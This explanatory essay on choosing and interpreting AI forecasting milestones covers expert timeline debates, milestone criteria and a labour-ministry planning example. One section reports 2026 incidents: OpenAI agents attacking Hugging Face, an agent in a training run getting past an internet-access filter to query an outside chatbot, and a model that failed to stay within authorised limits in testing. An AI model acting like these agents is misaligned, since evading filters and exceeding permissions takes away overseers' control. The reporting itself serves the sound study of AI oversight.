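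Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg combined a probe design from the 1980s with a method for taking planets apart, and argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to settle the whole reachable universe. Studies of futuristic technologies like this one seldom specify what AI would contribute. Another comparison is with fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days. This proves that physical things can multiply quickly, but is weak evidence that factories can.

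A second objection is that the future is too uncertain for this kind of forecasting to work. Epoch AI replies with two successes. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could reach space and gunpowder rockets could not, 41 years before a rocket got there. In 1945, Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites, about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it picked these examples because they worked. Both were also predictions about what was possible, and a reader at the time could not have used them to work out which year it would happen.

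The hardest objection is that nobody knows what superintelligence would be like, just as a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves. Epoch AI answers this by modelling something weaker, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If they could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter AIs surely could too. This is a good argument, but if the weaker AIs would need 50 years, we still wouldn't know how long the smarter ones would need. Such studies can therefore provide strong evidence for a short lag, but much weaker evidence for a long one.

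Binder's example also shows how much depends on the second step. He assumes abundant robot labour, which Lee doubted in a debate with Cotra about self-sufficient AI. Repeating the calculation with a limited number of robots, each needing repairs, would make it more useful to both Cotra and Lee.

### What the forecasters thought later

In early 2025, the three forecasters reviewed their conversation. Cotra had changed her mind the most. She had helped fund several tests of AI agents, with tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected AI to master these tests in two to three years, but it seemed on course to do so in 1 to 1.5 years. One commenter thought she was exaggerating, because on one set of cybersecurity problems, most models still failed nearly all of those that took the fastest human teams over 40 minutes.

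Consumer products had progressed more slowly than Cotra expected. She had thought an agent would book flights, reserve restaurants and do simple shopping well enough for her to use it before AI could do hour-long programming tasks, but the programming came first. If she had got both the faster test results and the personal assistant, she said, her timelines would have been as short as Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo gave the lack of an assistant hardly any weight because he had never expected useful assistants to arrive more than a year or two before superintelligence.

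Kokotajlo kept 2027 as his median for AGI. AI agents had improved faster than he expected in 2024, but companies had released large new models more slowly. Rodriguez later reported that his median for superintelligence had moved from 2027 to 2029, and the AI Futures Project has since moved its dates earlier again.

By the time Patel interviewed him in 2025, Erdil had cut his estimate of the time until remote work is fully automated from 40 years to about 30. In 2023 he had described a typical future in which AI won an olympiad gold medal in about five years and individual AI companies earned around $30 billion a year after ten. AI won the medal in less than two years, and in early 2025 a reviewer calculated that OpenAI was on course for that revenue in 2026. Erdil didn't cut his estimate further because he thought AI's ability to work coherently on long tasks had improved at roughly the rate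 he expected. His colleague Tamay Besiroglu expected full automation about 20% sooner than he did.

The 2023 conversation also produced something easier to check than either of its main questions. Kokotajlo sketched a scenario in six stages, and each forecaster said how likely AGI by 2027 would be if the world reached each stage on time:

| Stage reached | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
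| None yet (November 2023) | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 2: a popular general-purpose agent (mid-2024) | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 4: millions treat an agent as a coworker, and AI researchers are twice as productive (mid-2025) | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5: AI does basically all the work of AI research (early 2026) | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Kokotajlo later judged that the world had roughly reached stage 4, a few months late. In 2023, all three had said this would be strong evidence. It would have raised the odds of AGI by 2027 ninefold for Kokotajlo, twelvefold for Cotra and almost sevenfold for Erdil. The delay should make the update smaller, because it leaves less time before the deadline. The stages were also vague, as the participants noticed. Erdil's jump to 95% assumed that AI was doing nearly everything needed to run an AI company. He said he might not update at all if it was doing only the research.

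All of this evidence concerns AI's abilities and how people use them, not how quickly robots could build power stations. Someone who shared Erdil's doubts in 2023 about what happens *after* automation has therefore learned very little about that question since then.

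## How the milestones come apart, and how to choose among them

The eight cases differ in what has to happen besides better AI, and in who gets to say whether it has happened.

| Milestone | Needed besides better AI | Who decides | What a hit would show | What a miss would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do every task, or every occupation | Nothing, because feasibility is enough | Nobody | AI has no weak spots left at work | Perhaps only one stubborn task |
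| Metaculus's general AI | Somebody runs old tests, or a developer vouches for its model | Metaculus's administrators | Broad ability and, for the strong question, a capable robot | Weak AI, or nobody bothered to test it |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 (hit) | A company makes a serious attempt | The graders and the two forecasters | AI can write hard proofs | Very little |
| Automated coder | AI companies keep going at full speed | The company, if it tells anyone | AI can write a company's software without people | Slower progress, or a pause |
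| Self-sufficient AI | Robots run the mines, factories and power stations | Nobody | AI could survive without people | Weak AI, or people kept on for the last 1% of the work |
| World economy growing 30% a year | Wide adoption, new factories, statistics that register the output | National statistics offices | AI does most work and is expanding production | Little about AI's abilities |
| Hardware above 5% of US GDP by 2025 (missed) | Spending outruns falling prices, and American factories make the hardware | The Bureau of Economic Analysis | An enormous hardware boom | Almost nothing about AI |
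| Energy use up a thousandfold | Industry grows to a planetary scale, and people allow it | Energy statisticians | Machines are building machines in huge numbers | Slow industry, or people who stopped at a few hundredfold |

People outside the AI companies and forecasting groups judge four of these milestones: the olympiad, economic growth, the hardware share and energy use. But an olympiad medal has almost no economic effect, and the other three depend on so much besides capable AI that missing one is weak evidence about how capable AI is. Self-sufficient AI is much closer to what people worry about, but nobody judges whether it has been reached.

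### Six reasons the dates separate

An AI can pass a test without having the ability the test was supposed to measure. *Toward Better AI Milestones* (Newman, 2023) gives the example of chess, which people took as a test of reasoning until programs played well by searching through possible moves. Training can also raise a model's score without giving it that ability. Sarma and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options in the MMLU test 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions before. They also report that Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in a public ranking that differed substantially from the version it released.

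Falling prices affect milestones measured in money, as the hardware bet showed. Slow adoption and physical limits both delay the effects of AI, but different things shorten each delay. A law firm can reorganise quickly if a competitor starts winning its clients, whereas a shortage of chip factories lasts until somebody builds more.

Measurement fails when nobody runs the test, when the tasks are too short, or when people report their own experience inaccurately. In a randomised trial by METR that Sarma and colleagues cite, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster, so a milestone based on their reports would have shown a speedup instead of a slowdown.

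The last cause is deliberate restraint, in which a company or government could go further and decides not to.

| Cause | Effect on the milestone | What to look at after a surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow route to the test | Comes too early | The same model's score on unpublicised problems |
| Falling prices | May never come, however much people use | Quantities instead of spending |
| Slow adoption | Comes late | How many hours people work with AI |
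| Physical limits | Comes late or never | Waiting times for chips and power |
| Failed measurement | Happens unnoticed | Whether anyone ran a suitable test |
| Deliberate restraint | Comes late, by as long as somebody chooses | Unreleased models, pauses and new laws |

The cause of a miss should affect what a forecaster does next. If adoption was slow, she can reasonably keep the milestone and move the date. If prices fell, a later date may make the miss worse, and she needs a different milestone.

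### A model can exist without being released

OpenAI paused or held back its own work several times in 2026. In July, a large group of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

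On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run. The company also said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. It set no end date, and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

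A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) described a different kind of delay. OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

A pause in training delays the capability itself, whereas shelving a finished model delays only its release.

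The August pause was too short to matter for most forecasts. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, stopping all progress for two weeks would leave that length about 8% shorter than it would otherwise have been, and OpenAI stopped only part of its work. An open-ended pause could matter much more.

An unreleased model can meet some milestones but not others. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel defined AGI as a commercially available system, so an unreleased model doesn't qualify, however capable it is. Metaculus dates general AI from the first public description of the system, so an unreleased model could qualify if its developer described it. Release doesn't matter for the milestones in the AI Impacts survey, which require only that the system be feasible.

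Restraint may not fully explain the GPT-6.1 Astra case. An employer would hesitate to call a worker fully capable if he kept doing things without permission. If a milestone requires AI that can replace staff, a model with this fault may not have reached it even inside the company.

Which date to forecast depends on the decision the forecast will inform. Sarma and colleagues argue that security measures should respond to what a model can do, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Employment policy can rely more on what companies deploy.

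### Which answer would change a forecast?

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure how useful a question is. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewees named earlier events that they considered at least 10% likely and that would greatly change their answer. Each interview produced a conditional tree, a diagram of these events and how much each would change the probability of extinction. The team turned the events into 75 questions with proper resolution criteria.

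A good question is one whose answer we expect to remove a lot of uncertainty about the final outcome. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, give the formula for this value of information:

$$\text{VOI} = H(p) - q\,H(p_1) - (1-q)\,H(p_0)$$

Here $p$ is the current probability of the final outcome, $q$ is the chance that the answer will be yes, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities of the outcome after a yes and a no. The function $H$ measures uncertainty in bits:

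$$H(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$$

It is 1 when $x$ is 50% and 0 when the outcome is certain. McCaslin and colleagues report a question's score as a percentage of the highest possible value, which we can read as the share of the uncertainty that we expect the answer to remove.

We can use the formula to compare the two invented milestones from the earlier likelihood-ratio example: a month-long software project and world growth above 10%. The final question is whether automation will be fast, and we start with a 50% probability that it will be.

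| | Software test | Growth above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hit | 78% | about 10% |
| Belief in fast automation after a hit | 61% | 95% |
| Belief in fast automation after a miss | 11% | 45% |
| Uncertainty the answer should remove | 14% | 8% |

Before either deadline, the software test is the better question, because a hit on growth is so unlikely.

McCaslin and colleagues had eight superforecasters score a selection of their new questions alongside ten popular ones from forecasting websites. Among questions due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative. One new question asked whether AI systems would stop a substantial part of some country's people from voting, moving freely, going online or using their money. It scored 3.55%. A popular question about machines reaching parity with human intelligence, with a later deadline, scored 0.14%. A score that low means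 that the superforecasters were already fairly sure of the answer, or that learning it would hardly have changed their minds about extinction.

These scores are shaky. All eight superforecasters put the risk of extinction below 1%, and one person's strong opinion raised the score of the question about voting and movement. A separate group of experts, who thought extinction much more likely, valued somewhat different questions. The question these experts ranked second for 2030, about AI making purchases by itself, came from the bottom half of an initial screening. The team had included it at random to check the screening, which may therefore have rejected other good questions.

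The scores also depend on people predicting how they would react to events that haven't happened. The institute hopes to start checking in 2030 whether forecasters change their minds as they expected. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lists ten of the questions, so others can forecast those too.

The formula doesn't account for when the answer arrives. The highest score, 6.34%, went to a question about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050, followed by an ineffectual response. That would be strong evidence of danger, but it would come too late to warn anyone of those deaths.

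The method takes a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could help write the questions, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Dai and colleagues gave eight models 293 questions from a prediction market and asked for a related question that would resolve within a particular 30-day period. They measured how much the market price moved when the answer came out. The best models only narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing. This result may understate the models' ability, because traders often work out the likely answer beforehand, so the price moves early. But it gives no reason to expect that a model can simply replace the interviews.

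### Milestones that other milestones depend on

*Artificial Canaries* (Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a different way to find early warnings of a major development. Experts identify the advances that would have to come first, then draw a map with an arrow from each advance to whatever depends on it. An advance with many outgoing arrows is a good candidate for a warning, because reaching it could make several others possible. The paper calls these advances canaries, after the birds that miners used to detect bad air.

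In a rough map of the milestones covered so far, cheap, dexterous robots that can repair one another have arrows to self-sufficient AI, to a thousandfold rise in energy use and to the last manual occupations. A dexterous robot would also help with the model Ferrari in Metaculus's strong question. AI that can consistently finish week-long tasks has arrows to the automated coder and to AI research without people. The olympiad gold was famous and easy to check, but it would have been a poor canary because it has hardly any outgoing arrows. None of the later milestones requires AI to solve competition problems.

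Each arrow is a prediction, and experts get them wrong. Someone who shared Cotra's early expectations and watched for a useful personal assistant as the warning sign for automated programming would have been warned too late. It is therefore safer to watch several advances that lead to the same danger by different routes.

### Newman's four criteria

Newman starts from a familiar complaint, that people set a test for AI and then decide it didn't count once a program passes. He thinks a good milestone should:

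- have a clear definition and be easy to evaluate
- indicate real effects on the economy and society
- measure the thing we care about directly, unlike the bar exam, which GPT-4 could pass without being able to practise law
- have no degenerate solutions, meaning ways to satisfy the wording that miss the point

His example of a degenerate solution is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 1984 book by a simple program called Racter. It would have met a milestone for the first published book by an AI, although it interested readers only because a computer had written it.

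Newman prefers real work to artificial tests. He notes that AI had often beaten expectations on exams and games, while self-driving cars kept falling short. But measuring AI on real work has a problem he calls self-pollution. Suppose we measure the share of open requests on public software projects that an AI can handle. Once AI can handle one kind of request, people use it to clear those requests, and only the harder ones stay open. The AI's score could therefore stay close to zero no matter how much the AI improves.

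One remedy, which David Glazer suggested to him, is to count how many of the *closed* requests AI handled without human help. Another is to fix the list of tasks in advance. Tom Davidson weighted tasks by their 2020 value, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel compares AI with professionals by 2025 standards. A fixed list stops people from removing the easy tasks, but it slowly goes out of date and may leak into training data unless kept secret.

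Newman thinks only two of his own suggestions seem to meet every criterion: acing the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. But the Putnam seems to fail his second criterion because, as with the olympiad, nobody pays for the solutions. The laundry is a much better choice. The robot has to work in several houses its developers have never seen, with only the short explanation a house-sitter would get, which would test many of Lee's doubts about robots.

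### Precise questions and questions that matter

Newman's difficulty is general. We can usually make a question more precise by moving it away from what we care about, or bring it closer by leaving more to someone's judgement.

The philosopher Toby Ord prefers a milestone closely tied to his purpose, which is to know how long people have to prepare. He forecasts when AI would be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. One reader objected that people would argue for years about whether AI could take over. Ord agreed that the definition was vague, but said no precise one would serve his purpose. If he forecast the automation of 99% of remote jobs instead, he would still have to work out how that date related to the deadline for making AI safe. He would also have to worry about jobs that people reserve for humans for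 legal or personal reasons, even though those reasons have nothing to do with the danger.

The value-of-information formula puts both faults on one scale. Suppose an event we care about has a 50% chance of happening. We could ask about it directly and let a panel decide, knowing that panels get such things wrong 15% of the time. Or we could ask about something precise, whose answer nobody disputes but which matches the answer we want only 80% of the time. The vague question removes 39% of our uncertainty and the precise one 28%. If the panel was wrong 25% of the time, the vague question would remove only 19%, and the precise one would be better. (All of these error rates are invented.)

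A vague milestone is therefore worth accepting if the judges are good and the available proxies are poor. It's much riskier if the judges have an interest in the answer, as AI companies do when they announce their own milestones.

### Is one milestone worth looking for?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that no capability threshold will suddenly transform the economy, because companies still have to build products around the AI and reorganise their work, which takes years. Businesses and governments would therefore learn nothing about what to do next from a company's announcement that it has AGI. Cotra, by contrast, thinks a well-chosen milestone, such as self-sufficient AI, can show where people really disagree.

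Sarma and colleagues consider a related objection, that AI's abilities are too uneven for "AGI" to refer to a single point. They reply that "every task at expert level" is a coherent definition even if AI is much better at some tasks than others, but progress towards it is hard to interpret. AI that beats people in 80% of fields could be close to meeting the definition or very far from it, depending on which fields remain.

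They are also wary of using milestones to trigger policies automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and spread to millions of users, and policy didn't change dramatically in response to any one of these events. They would instead use milestones to prompt a reassessment, for example when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks. OpenAI's pauses are consistent with this view, because the company was responding to what its agents had done rather than to AI reaching a forecast date or score.

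Ord himself objects to single dates because he thinks experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident about the timing. He thinks we should plan for a wide range of dates. His median for transformative AI is 2038, but he gives an 80% chance to the range from 3 to 100 years away. Even Kokotajlo, whom people think of as predicting AI very soon, had a similarly shaped forecast. His most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of it happening by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance to dates more than 25 years away.

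AI timelines affect which projects are worthwhile. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much influence, and he gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives before then. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have, though someone who planned around a single early date would decide not to write it.

One reader agreed with much of this but thought most people should still concentrate on early dates. If AI arrives soon, the reader argued, fewer people will have prepared and the danger will be greater, so each person's work matters more. It is also easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. Another reader accepted the broad range of dates but doubted that people were preparing for the early end of it, because much research on AI's other problems assumes there will be years to act on the results.

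The first reply is compatible with Ord's forecast, because it concerns how much each year matters and not how likely it is. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives early and an hour's work is worth five times as much if it does. The early case then accounts for $0.2 \times 5 = 1$ unit of expected value and the late case for $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$, so preparing for the early case is slightly better even though it is unlikely. (The factor of five is invented, and the whole argument depends on it.)

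Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works well against treating an announcement of AGI as a reason to act, but less well against narrower milestones, such as AI that can help make a pathogen, where the right response is fairly clear and can't wait for companies to reorganise. Good milestones are also more useful when a forecast covers a wide range of dates, because someone who already feels sure of the date has little to learn from them.

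### Three milestones for a labour ministry

Suppose that a labour ministry wants to know how quickly to build income support and retraining for office workers who lose their jobs to AI. Sarma and colleagues think that employment policy can mostly respond to effects that people have observed, but that the laws, budgets and training places take years to prepare. In this example, they take four years. The ministry picks an early, a middle and a late milestone:

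- **Capability, by the end of 2027:** AI completes at least 80% of 300 week-long office assignments at less than half of what the staff cost. The ministry collects the assignments from employers and keeps them secret. An independent institute runs the test with a fixed harness and budget, and professionals grade the work without knowing who did it.
- **Deployment, by the end of 2030:** an official survey finds that people use AI in at least 20% of all working hours. That is between the economists' overall forecast and their forecast for rapid AI progress in the study by Karger and colleagues.
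- **Outcome, by the end of 2032:** employment in ten office occupations, chosen in advance, is at least 15% lower than in 2026, while employment elsewhere has fallen by less than 3%. The second condition is there to exclude an ordinary recession.

| Capability | Deployment | Outcome | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Hit | Hit | AI is replacing office workers, and they need the full system |
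| Hit | Hit | Miss | People work with AI and keep their jobs, so retraining matters more than income support |
| Hit | Miss | Hit | Firms cut jobs in anticipation, a few heavy users replaced many people, or the survey missed much of the use |
| Hit | Miss | Miss | Something is holding adoption back, and job losses may still come |
| Miss | Hit | Hit | The test was too hard, and cheap, imperfect AI was enough to replace people |
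| Miss | Hit | Miss | People use AI widely but for small tasks |
| Miss | Miss | Hit | Something else, such as foreign competition, probably caused the losses |
| Miss | Miss | Miss | Little has happened yet, and the ministry should repeat the test |

The ministry can't wait for the whole pattern. If it starts building after a hit at the end of 2027, the system will be ready at the end of 2031, a year before the last deadline. If it waits for the survey at the end of 2030, workers may have no support until the end of 2034. So it would make sense to draft the laws and plan the training after the first hit, and to commit most of the money only if the survey shows that use is spreading. If AI misses the first milestone, the ministry should repeat the test every year, because a 2028 model could easily pass.

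The ministry should also ask AI companies to let the institute test their unreleased models, and record those results separately. If only a shelved model passes, the ministry should start drafting the laws anyway, because the company could still release it long before the ministry could finish a system that takes four years to build.
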